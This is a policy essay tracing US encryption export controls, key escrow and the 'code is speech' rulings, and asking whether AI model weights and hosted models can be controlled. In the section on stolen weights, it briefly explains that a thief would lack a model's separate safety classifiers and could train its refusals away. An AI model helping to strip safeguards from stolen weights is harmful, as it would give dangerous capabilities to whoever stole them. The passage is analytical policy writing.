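Each of these attacks opened a single message or file, and reading traffic in bulk would have required much faster ones. The NSA has not published what it could do, but the million-dollar machine Wiener designed would have found a 40-bit key in less than half a second. A government could therefore easily have read traffic encrypted with exported products in bulk. By 1997 even a graduate student could break 40-bit encryption, so these products gave foreign customers little protection.

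### Weak code that outlived the rules

Export-grade encryption caused trouble long after exporters stopped needing a licence for anything stronger. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the two computers first agree on a cipher. In the 1990s programmers added export-grade ciphers to web software to comply with the rules. They left these ciphers in after 2000 so that the software would still work with old programs, and most people forgot about them.

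On 3 March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues at INRIA had discovered. An attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a website can request export-grade encryption from the website, which replies with a 512-bit public key. Because of bugs, many browsers accept this weak key even though they never requested one. The attacker then calculates the matching secret key and can read or alter everything that follows.

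By 2015 that calculation took hours, but an attacker could still use it against live connections. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Attack of the week* (2015) that many servers reused the same weak key because making new ones takes computing work. An attacker could therefore break the key once and use it against later visitors' connections. Green listed the websites of the NSA, the White House and the tax authority among those at risk, along with the FBI's page for submitting tips.

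Two months later some of the same researchers announced a related attack, Logjam, on the key-sharing method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. Two computers agree on a large prime number *p* and another number *g*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g*^*a* is divided by *p*. The other picks a secret number *b* and sends the remainder for *g*^*b*. Each can then calculate the remainder for *g*^*ab*, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper has to work out *a* or *b* from the numbers sent over the network, which is extremely hard if *p* is long enough.

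The export rules had limited the prime *p* to 512 bits. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that most of the work needed to break a connection depends only on *p*, so an attacker can do it in advance. They spent a week on each of the two most common 512-bit primes and could then break a connection in about 70 seconds. Apache, a widely used web server, had one of those primes built in, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable sites used that prime.

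Logjam exploited a flaw in the rules that browsers and servers follow, whereas FREAK needed a bug in the browser. The server signed its weak numbers without signing the name of the cipher it had chosen, so an attacker could pass them off as part of an ordinary strong connection.

| Servers | Open to FREAK, 3 March 2015 | Open to Logjam, early 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
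| Encrypted websites that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |
| All encrypted websites | 26.3% | Not given |
| Servers that pass on email, with encryption | Not given | 14.8% |

The figures for FREAK come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who scanned the whole internet every day, and those for Logjam from a summary by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015). Both sets of figures count servers that an attacker could have exploited, not people who were attacked. Administrators responded quickly once they knew, and the share of trusted sites open to FREAK fell to 6.5 per cent.

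The controls therefore did harm that nobody took into account in the 1990s. The government had meant to weaken the encryption that foreigners used, but fifteen years after it relaxed the rules, the leftover code still endangered Americans who visited the government's own websites.

### Reading messages by other routes

The NSA could also obtain messages without relying on weak exported encryption. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents about PRISM, a programme begun in 2007 through which the agency obtained emails, chats, photographs and files from large American internet companies. One document credited it with more than 77,000 intelligence reports. Journalists reported that the NSA had direct access to the companies' systems, though Google and Apple denied taking part. Encryption between a customer and a company gives no protection against such collection, because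 the company can read the messages when they arrive.

The other programme, BULLRUN, was an effort to defeat encryption itself. According to Jarvis and Martin, its methods included searching for keys with supercomputers, influencing international standards and persuading companies to put hidden weaknesses in their products. The New York Times reported that the NSA had built a flaw into a standard method of generating the random numbers that programs use to make keys. RSA Data Security's successor had made this generator the default in one of its products, and Whittaker repeats the allegation that the NSA paid it $10 million to do so. According to a British intelligence document from 2010, the American effort had been under way for the past decade, so it would have begun at about the time the export rules ended.

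The agency may also have broken some encryption by calculation alone. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a government could afford to do the advance computation Logjam requires for a 1,024-bit prime, although it would be far more expensive than for 512 bits. So many systems shared the same few primes that doing this for one of them could open the traffic of 66 per cent of the private networks that companies run over the internet. They thought the leaked documents were consistent with the NSA having done this, but the documents don't prove it.

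The agencies may still have lost something. Baker still thinks the NSA was right to fear strong encryption and that people are only beginning to see criminals and terrorists benefit from it. The export controls had never helped with the best-protected targets, because the major powers designed their own ciphers, some of which were already unbreakable in practice. The controls were useful against everyone else, such as companies, small governments and careless criminals, who used whatever encryption came with their software. Much of these users' data later ended up with American companies, and the government could ask those companies for it.

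### The Clipper chip and key escrow

The government's main alternative to weak encryption was key escrow, and the White House announced its first scheme, the Clipper chip, on 16 April 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher called Skipjack, which the NSA had designed and kept secret. The government would split a copy of each chip's unique key in two and give one half to the Treasury and the other to the Commerce Department's standards institute. Police with a court order could obtain both halves. The telephone would send an extra block of data with each call so that police could find the right key.

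Nobody had to buy the chip, but the government planned to order so many that it would become the standard. The public disliked the idea from the start. The standards institute asked for comments, and only two of the 320 it received were favourable. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against the chip, a large number for the internet of the time, and in a CNN/Time poll of March 1994, 80 per cent of Americans opposed it. Critics did not trust the government to hold the keys, and many suspected that it would later ban all other encryption. Senator Patrick Leahy asked why any sophisticated criminal would use a code whose keys the government held.

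Historians disagree about the industry's first reaction to the Clipper chip. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley 2019) says that business leaders supported it because it promised easier exports. New America reports that 26 of the largest computer companies criticised it within weeks. Both accounts are partly true, since AT&T agreed to put the chip in a telephone but also belonged to the group that complained.

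In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found that a user could bypass the extra block of data by trial and error and keep Skipjack's strong encryption, leaving the police unable to read the calls. New America calls this the final death blow. It may have been for the chip, but the policy went on for another three years. From 1995 the administration tried to persuade companies to build escrow into their software, with private firms holding the keys. It renamed the idea "key recovery", hoping customers would want a spare key in case they lost their own.

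In return, the administration offered the 56-bit export licences of late 1996, which lasted six months at a time and depended on a company's progress towards key recovery. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA Data Security, formed an alliance to work on key recovery, and more than forty others joined. It is hard to say how sincere they were. Less than a year later, RSA's head, Jim Bidzos, wrote in the New York Times that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

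### Who defeated key escrow

The administration gave up on escrow around the end of 1997. To find out why, Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people who had taken part in the dispute, and in early 2021 they interviewed the eleven who agreed. Five had worked for the government or advised it, two came from the software industry, and the other four were campaigners and independent experts.

Most of them named the industry's fear of losing foreign customers as the main cause or one of them. Bruce McConnell, who had helped lead the administration's committee on encryption, said that industry was "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". The industry argued that a French or German company would never buy a product that American officials could unlock. Microsoft did most of the lobbying, often through trade associations, and supported civil-liberties groups that wanted the same result. Bidzos and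 Bill Gates had spent a day planning how to bring down the encryption rules.

Baker remembered that "nobody looked too closely" at the claim about foreign customers. He thought companies might have been able to sell a product in Turkey with keys that only Turkish courts could release. But companies did not rely on the NSA to tell them what would sell, and none wanted to try.

Opposition from foreign governments made the industry's case much stronger. The United States asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of 29 mostly rich countries, to endorse escrow. France agreed, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected, and the organisation left escrow out of its 1997 guidelines. That October the European Commission rejected it, warning that people who feared monitoring might stay off the internet. Without a common system, American products with escrow would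 have had to compete abroad against products without it.

Technical experts also attacked the policy. In May 1997 a group that included Diffie and Blaze argued that a key-recovery system for the whole internet would be enormously complex and would make everyone less secure. One campaigner told Jarvis and Martin that the group's paper stopped officials from saying "trust us". Jarvis and Martin doubt that such arguments decided the matter, because a government may accept a security risk if it thinks the benefit is worth it.

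Judges had begun to rule on the export controls, with mixed results, but McConnell said the lawsuits never came up in briefings for senior officials and the President. Richard George, a technical director at the NSA, disagreed with nearly everyone else. He said the court rulings were the main reason the controls were dropped and that industry had little influence, though his job may have kept him from seeing much of the lobbying.

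The study is the best evidence available on the end of escrow, but it draws on eleven people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier, and lobbyists and campaigners have an interest in remembering their work as decisive. McConnell's account is more persuasive than most because he was on the losing side of the argument and close to the decision.

### Why the export rules followed

The export controls outlasted escrow by about two years. Jarvis and Martin did not set out to explain why the controls were later dropped, but the two policies were closely connected, because the administration had been using export licences to get companies to cooperate with escrow. Once it gave up on escrow, it had less to gain from withholding licences, and companies kept pressing for looser controls.

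By 1998, business groups were claiming very large losses. The Economic Strategy Institute, a research group, predicted that year that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The wide range suggests that the estimate was mostly guesswork, but the government had no convincing figure of its own to counter it.

Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the SAFE Act in 1996 to abolish most of the controls and forbid compulsory escrow. The bill eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House, but it never became law. The President could have resisted it, since 258 votes was short of the 290 needed to override a veto if every member voted, but he would have been defending an unpopular rule against both parties. Some of the industry's strongest supporters came from rural districts and hoped the internet would make their voters less isolated.

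The courts may also have mattered more in 1999 than in 1997. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled against the government in the case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. Four months later the White House announced that it would remove most of the controls. The timing suggests a connection, but the government has not said that the ruling caused the change.

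The policy still had powerful defenders. Bidzos recalled President Clinton telling him in 1997 that he had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were all urging caution. In September 1999 the White House overruled the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies, and many of the campaigners were surprised to have won.

The two explanations for the policy's defeat, that it could not work and that powerful people opposed it, overlap. McConnell said officials felt by late 1997 that the horses were out of the barn, and saw no reason to go on holding back American industry. William Reinsch, who ran the export controls at the Commerce Department, reasoned that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better that they buy it from American firms, whose products the government understood. Officials who believed that foreign products would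 soon replace American ones could expect less and less from the controls, while the cost to American companies grew.

Even so, PGP had been abroad since 1991 and the controls lasted until 2000, so the software's ability to cross borders did not force the government to act when it did. The National Research Council committee called in 1996 for a policy that promoted the wide use of cryptography, but it recommended relaxing the export controls gradually and keeping some of them, because it thought they still provided a useful delay. The administration abandoned most of the controls when it decided that the delay no longer outweighed the political and commercial disadvantages.

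Whittaker suggests that the controls may also have been dropped because the agencies realised they could get what they needed from internet companies. In 1997 the administration had chosen to let these companies collect as much data about their customers as they liked. She admits she has no hard proof, but this would help explain why the agencies' defeat did them less harm than they had predicted.

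### The politics of AI in 2026

If the controls fell mainly for political reasons, anyone who uses them as a precedent should ask whether the politics of AI are similar. Public opinion is very different. In 1994 most of the public opposed the government's encryption plans, but in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast. A government that tried to slow AI down would start with most people sharing its concern.

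However, the two polls covered different things. In 1994, people were judging a specific device that would help the police listen to phone calls. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still object to a specific law, especially one that lets inspectors examine private computers or makes a popular service more expensive.

AI has also split the old alliance between Silicon Valley and the privacy groups. Baker's rule of thumb was that the two usually win when they work together, and that the privacy groups are much weaker alone. Encryption united them because it protected customers from the government and helped companies sell software. Whittaker defends encryption as firmly as anyone did in the 1990s, but she regards the large AI companies as a threat to privacy because they need ever more data to train their models.

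The companies do not agree among themselves either. Andreessen opposes restrictions for much the same reasons as the critics of the encryption export rules, while Anthropic supported California's law on large AI developers and has asked for a lower compute threshold than the one it first backed. A company's public support for rules may not last if they become expensive. RSA Data Security joined the key-recovery alliance when that made exporting easier, but within a year its chief executive was attacking key recovery in the newspapers.

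Foreign sales could bring the companies back together. Woodward and Rogoyski already advise other governments to use open-weight models to protect themselves from American restrictions. Microsoft warned of the same reaction in the 1990s, saying that customers abroad would not trust a product under American control. The warning is less persuasive while only American and Chinese companies can build the most advanced models. Washington would find it much harder to ignore if foreign customers found a model that was nearly as good without the restrictions.

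## Whether "code is speech" protects AI models from control

Opponents of the encryption controls also argued that the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to restrict speech, protects programs because they are writing like any other. "Code is speech" became the slogan for this argument, and people now use it against controls on AI models. The argument is separate from the futility claim, because whether a law is constitutional does not depend on whether the police can enforce it.

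People often combine the legal argument that code is speech with the practical argument that AI models can't be controlled once released. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, says in a single sentence that nobody can meaningfully control weights after their release and that the protection for code as speech is an obstacle to restrictions. Knapp, in *If the US Government Won’t Respect Freedom of Speech*, defends AI companies by appealing to "code AS speech" and also says that if something can be done, it will be done. He remembers the 1990s as a victory for freedom fighters. The court rulings of the time were much narrower than the slogan suggests, and they bound only American officials.

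### How judges test a restriction on speech

American judges are most suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before publication, for example by requiring a licence. They worry that an official can quietly refuse people he dislikes, and that writers will censor themselves to stay on good terms with him. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set conditions for such licensing. The official must decide within a short, fixed time, and the applicant must be able to get a quick court ruling. The official must also go to court and prove his case, though judges disagree about whether this last condition always applies. The government may also block a publication that would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country, but it can rarely prove that.

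For other restrictions, the test depends on what the law targets. If a law singles out speech for its message, judges apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that no milder rule would work, and it usually loses. If a law targets something else and limits speech only as a side effect, judges apply intermediate scrutiny, which laws often survive. The government needs an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the law may not restrict much more speech than that reason requires. The usual example is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The law protected draft cards because the army's call-up system used them, regardless of their owners' views on the war.

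### Karn and Bernstein

The engineer Philip Karn wanted to export a disk with the source code from Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, the book the State Department had already cleared. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against him. The judge assumed the code was speech, but he thought the government was restricting it for what it could do on a computer, not for any idea in it. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the rule. Karn appealed, and the appeals court sent the case back, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

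A month after Karn lost, a judge in California took a different view in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, who had devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Bernstein had described it in a paper, in source code, and in English instructions that restated the code. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish any of these. It did not concede that the paper was exempt until June 1995, after he had sued.

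Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest the export rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn data into a short string from which nobody can recover the original. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd because a programmer can easily build encryption out of a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

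Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech. Later that year she held that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. When the Commerce Department took over export controls on commercial encryption, Bernstein added it to his lawsuit, and on 25 August 1997 Patel ruled against its regulations too. She ordered officials not to enforce them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. Two weeks later she suspended the order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

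### The ruling of May 1999

On 6 May 1999, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, because it lets them state a method exactly and lets others test it.

The government replied that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine without telling its user anything. Fletcher answered that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that it controls nothing until someone compiles it. She also objected that the government's argument would let officials license speech once computers obeyed spoken commands, which she expected to happen soon. In a footnote, she added that the Supreme Court had not considered whether burning a draft card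 had a practical use, such as keeping warm, when it decided O'Brien's case.

Having found that the code was speech, the judge easily found fault with the licensing rules. The Commerce Department could refuse a licence whenever it thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which she considered hardly a limit at all. The department had 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline and no court could review the outcome. The government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would do immediate damage to the country.

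Fletcher emphasised that the ruling was narrow. Much software surely expresses nothing, she wrote, and she gave no opinion on whether object code, the version a computer runs, has any protection. She also left open whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applied. She objected to a licensing system with vague criteria, no firm deadline and no court review, so a system without those faults might have survived. A government that wanted to license the release of AI models could try to write such a system.

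Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine. Few people can read it, he wrote, and most of those who want it only want to keep their messages secret. He thought Bernstein might win a claim about his own academic work, but should not be able to overturn the rules for everyone. The rules exempted print, which is how PGP's source code had left the country as a book, and Nelson took the exemption as evidence that they were aimed at working software and not at ideas. Judge Myron Bright, who voted for Bernstein, acknowledged that Nelson had a point and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to hear the case.

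The Supreme Court never heard Bernstein's case. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear it before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion in a brief order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The government loosened its rules before the rehearing could take place. The lawsuit continued for several more years, although the law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the State Department settled with Bernstein after the rules changed. Bernstein challenged the new rules, eventually acting as his own lawyer. In October 2003 the judge dismissed the case and told him to come back if the government made a concrete threat. Lawyers still cite the May 1999 opinion for its reasoning, but it binds no court.

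### Junger and the DVD case

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 officials told him that four of his five programs fell under the export rules. He could export a printed textbook chapter that contained code, but an electronic copy might need a licence. A trial judge ruled against him in July 1998, writing that people usually export such code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas", according to the legal site Internet Library.

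In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed the trial court's decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The judges thought that what the code can do matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons under intermediate scrutiny. The government would then have to show that the harm it feared was real and that its rules would reduce it. The judges did not say whether it could, and they sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the rules, which the Commerce Department had since amended.

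Orin Kerr, another law professor, soon pointed out a problem with this reasoning, in a passage that Rozenshtein quotes. The Sixth Circuit had protected source code because it is a good way of conveying ideas about programming, but everything is a good way of conveying ideas about itself. The best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it to someone, and robbing a bank is an effective way to teach bank robbery. If conveying ideas in this way were enough for protection, the First Amendment would cover every object and every act.

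The third appeals court to consider whether code is speech upheld a restriction on it. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that removed the copy protection from film DVDs, and studios sued him under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York accepted that code can be speech when one programmer sends it to another, and it did not limit this to source code. It still upheld the ban because the law applied to the program only for its ability to make a computer unlock a DVD, which the judges held was not speech.

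### What the rulings did to the export rules

The sequence of events does not support as direct a link between the courts and the end of the export controls as many people believe. Hoffman, for example, tells the story of the PGP book under the heading "Thus ended export controls on cryptography", and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which backed Bernstein's lawsuit, has said that the case changed the export regulations.

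| Date | In court | Export rules |
|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | Karn loses | State Department licensing continues |
| Late 1996 | Patel rules against the State Department's system | Commercial encryption moves to the Commerce Department |
| August to September 1997 | Patel rules against the new system, then suspends her order | Licensing continues |
| 1998 | Junger loses at trial | Government frees most exports of 56-bit products |
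| May 1999 | Bernstein wins his appeal, with the order still suspended | Licensing continues |
| September 1999 | Appeals court withdraws the Bernstein opinion | White House announces that it will drop most controls |
| January 2000 | No ruling | New rules take effect |
| Later in 2000 | Junger wins his appeal | The controls he challenged have already changed |

No lasting court order made the government stop requiring licenses for encryption exports, and the Supreme Court did not rule on any of these cases. The lawsuits may still have influenced the government's policy. Officials could see that they might lose, and the rules of January 2000 made it easier to publish source code, which was what Bernstein and Junger had wanted to do. But commercial and political pressure also favored looser rules.

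### The printed-gun case

The Third Circuit was much less receptive to the slogan in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, decided on 12 February 2026. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. The company argued that all computer code is protected speech, and it lost. Judge Cheryl Krause reviewed Bernstein, Junger and Corley and found that they did not support so broad a rule.

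Krause held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, meaning code that nobody uses, or intends to use, to express anything. Anyone claiming protection has to show that the particular use being restricted communicates ideas. A court should consider the kind of code, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, it communicates. Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because code can carry out a task just by existing and a score cannot. She added that if all code were speech, laws against spreading viruses and ransomware would be in doubt. She thought code was closer to an aeronautical chart, which conveys information but which earlier courts had treated as a product, like a compass.

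The Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files are speech, because Defense Distributed's complaint had not explained what its files contained or how people used them, and the company had turned down a chance to add those details. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even says the ruling improves technology companies' chances, since it confirms that some code qualifies as speech.

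The Supreme Court may now take up the question it did not address in the 1990s. In its August 2026 petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates "without more", or only code with further signs of expression. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, and the state filed its brief on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). By early December, the justices had not said whether they would hear the case.

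### Research papers and training code

These cases suggest that First Amendment protection for each part of an AI system may depend on whether people read it to learn something or only run it. Research papers are the easiest case because people write them to be read. The State Department dropped its claim that Bernstein's paper needed a license, and the Ninth Circuit wrote that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment".

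Training code, the program that builds a model from data, closely resembles Snuffle. Researchers read one another's code to see exactly how a method works, and Rozenshtein prints the code for a toy model that anyone who knows basic Python can follow. Like Snuffle, training code does little by itself, since it needs data and a lot of compute to produce anything dangerous. A judge who followed *Junger* would probably treat a ban on publishing it as a restriction on speech and apply intermediate scrutiny. One who followed the Third Circuit would first ask for evidence that people read the code, which would be easy to provide for a published research program and harder for a company's internal software.

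None of this gives anyone a right to run the code on 25,000 chips. A limit on the compute used for training would leave programmers free to post the code, print it and teach it. The Supreme Court has said that the government can require a newspaper to get a building permit for its printing plant, because a rule that applies to all buildings poses little danger of censorship. A licence for large data centres looks much more like a building permit than like the rules Bernstein challenged, as long as officials don't use it to punish a company for its opinions.

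### Whether weights are speech

Developers of open-weight models have the most to gain from the slogan "code is speech." In early 2024 the Commerce Department was reportedly considering export controls on some AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned the government, citing the encryption cases, that controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein wrote his essay in reply.

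He argues that weights fall outside the protection that Bernstein's case gave source code. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but they use weights almost entirely to make a computer run a model. A typical model has billions of weights, and even a skilled engineer cannot tell what they mean by reading the numbers. He compares them to object code, which programmers also seldom read. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that nobody writes weights, since a computer produces them during training. Leading experts needed months and a lot of computing power just to begin working out what goes on inside a medium-sized model.

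The best argument on the other side is that those experts do study weights to learn something, and they cannot do so without the file. Rozenshtein considers a similar objection, that weights are scientific data like the output of a DNA sequencer, which is just as unreadable in its raw form. He replies that the main use of weights is still to run the model. Kerr's padlock comparison also applies, because a locksmith can learn a great deal by taking a lock apart, but that does not make the lock speech. The Third Circuit's test depends on the particular use, however, so a researcher who shares weights with colleagues for study might have a better claim than a company that releases them to the public. *Corley* also helps the open-weight side a little, since the judges were willing to treat even object code as speech between programmers.

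Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, a ban on weights might violate the rights of people who need them to use a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is not speech. He thinks this matters little in practice, because most people use models that run on a company's servers. Second, someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny, as it did against O'Brien.

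Other lawyers think language models deserve more protection than this. Michel Paradis (2024) argues that laws aimed at these models raise urgent First Amendment questions. He draws on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies exercise editorial judgement when they choose what to show their users. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same idea to AI companies, which choose the training data and decide what a model should refuse to do. The idea is harder to apply to a model's weights. The public can usually read the result of an editor's choices, but nobody can see a company's choices in a file of weights, even if thousands of them shaped it.

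No appeals court has decided whether model weights are speech. Rozenshtein has the stronger argument under existing cases, at least against a general right to distribute weights. A ban would still have to satisfy other legal requirements. A judge might also be more sympathetic to a challenge if officials could refuse permission for any reason.

### Access to a hosted model

A person who uses a hosted model sends it questions and reads its answers, without receiving its weights or source code. The First Amendment is supposed to protect reading, so restricting access to a model may raise a harder constitutional question than restricting its weights.

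Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive information and judge it for themselves, whatever its source. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reply that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no right to receive it as speech. The law professor Peter Salib takes a middle position. He agrees that there is no protected speech without a protected speaker, but points out that the First Amendment also applies, less strictly, to rules about listening and about tools such as loudspeakers. He thinks rules about AI output belong in that group. His view seems the most workable of the three because it would let a government restrict a dangerous capability but not ban a model for its politics.

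The question became urgent in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from two of its models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) responded that code is still speech, and that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption. It argued that people need such tools to express themselves, and that export controls are especially easy to abuse when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. It accepted that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might eventually justify limited regulation.

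The part about standards is the most persuasive, because the Ninth Circuit objected to unlimited official discretion in Bernstein's case. The court also rejected the idea that a rule harms free speech less if it cuts a speaker off only from foreigners. The comparison is weaker on the code itself, because Bernstein wanted to publish a program for others to read, whereas Anthropic keeps its weights and code secret and sells access to what they produce. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called "code is speech" a kind of "copium", slang for a comforting delusion. He wanted lawyers to look for cases showing that people express themselves by making and using AI, and thought it should matter a lot that the technology is a language model.

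A court could also decide the matter without ruling on the constitutional question. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. The Commerce Department's rules leave object code out of that definition and do not treat potential access as a release. The department might reply that a user can copy a model's abilities by distillation, or training another model on its answers. But people can also work back from object code to source code with enough effort, and the rules still exclude object code. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models are informational materials, a category that Congress has protected from some sanctions.

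The government's other dispute with Anthropic raises a free-speech issue that does not depend on whether code is speech and could arise for a company selling any product. Officials labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and for spying on Americans. The EFF argued in court that the label punished the company for its public stance, and a judge temporarily blocked the sanctions.

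Legal protection for speech may be weakest where AI models are hardest for the government to control. Weights have a weak claim to be speech, but once a developer has published them, nobody can recall the copies. A hosted model's answers have a better claim to be speech, but the company that runs the model can cut off every user in the world within hours.

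## Whether a finished AI model can be held back

A model that cost more than $100 million to train can fit on a portable hard drive. Anyone who gets the model's weights can use it without repeating the training, so the shortage of chips that makes a frontier model hard to create gives much less protection once the model exists. Someone can steal or leak the weights, or the developer can publish them. Even without the weights, a rival can train its own model on the answers that the original gives to customers.

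### Leaked and stolen weights

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. It offered the files to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone leaked the whole family by posting a link on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download it. The licence did little to keep the models from other people, just as the "US only" label on PGP had done little to keep that software in the United States.

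Meta had trained the largest LLaMA model for about three weeks on 2,048 data-centre chips, but the smallest one needed little computing power to run. On 10 March a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, published a program that ran it on a MacBook. His program stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which cut the file from roughly 13 gigabytes to 4. Three days later a group at Stanford University announced that it had taught the same model to follow instructions for less than $600. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that helped people get the files, but it could do nothing about the copies on people's own computers. That July it published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

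Fewer people could use a stolen frontier model, because running one takes at least two servers full of the latest chips. A foreign intelligence service can get those, but a hobbyist usually can't.

The size of a model's file is less of an obstacle to theft than it seems. Nesov guessed that one of Anthropic's models takes up 3.6 terabytes, which would take eight hours to send at a gigabit a second. A company with many customers also sends out a lot of data. If it sent 300 million people 1,000 words a day each, or about 6 kilobytes per person, it would send 1.8 terabytes a day, so the stolen file would equal two days of ordinary traffic. A company can slow theft by capping how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights.

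The thief might also get a more dangerous model than paying customers have. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic protects one of its models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block risky requests. The classifiers are separate from the model, so someone who stole only the weights would not have them. The model would still refuse some requests because of its training, but the thief could train those refusals away.

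A government can do more before a model is stolen than after. Beforehand, it can set security standards for AI companies, warn them about spies and screen the people they hire. Afterwards, it can prosecute the thief and try to keep him from getting chips, but it cannot get the file back. People with legitimate access can also leak a model. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model.

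Stealing access to a model is different from stealing its weights, though people sometimes confuse the two. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos, an Anthropic model then meant for a few chosen companies, on the day Anthropic announced its plan to release it to them. That was a serious lapse, but a company can end such access by closing an account, which would not stop someone running stolen weights on his own machines.

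### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the files a thief would otherwise have to steal. Anyone who has them can run, alter and keep the model, whatever the developer or a government decides later.

The hardware needed to run a model depends on its size. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about running a 27-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen on his laptop (Willison 2026). At 4 bits per weight, that model takes up about 14 gigabytes. The largest open-weight models have a trillion weights or more and need a server with eight recent data-centre chips. Renting one would cost about $770 a day, assuming $4 an hour for each chip.

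A government can forbid its own companies to publish weights, though in the United States it might have to defend the ban in court. It can stop its own agencies from using foreign models, and it can order websites to remove the files, which would make them harder to get but leave existing copies in place. It has little power over a developer in another country. American officials have considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply. That would restrict what the developers can buy, but they could still publish their models. According to Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the government had taken no such step by mid-October 2026.

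### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are far from being years behind the closed ones, so a government can't worry about the closed ones alone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as of 3 December with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The lag is the number of days between a developer publishing a model's weights and the earlier date when the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as well.

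| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
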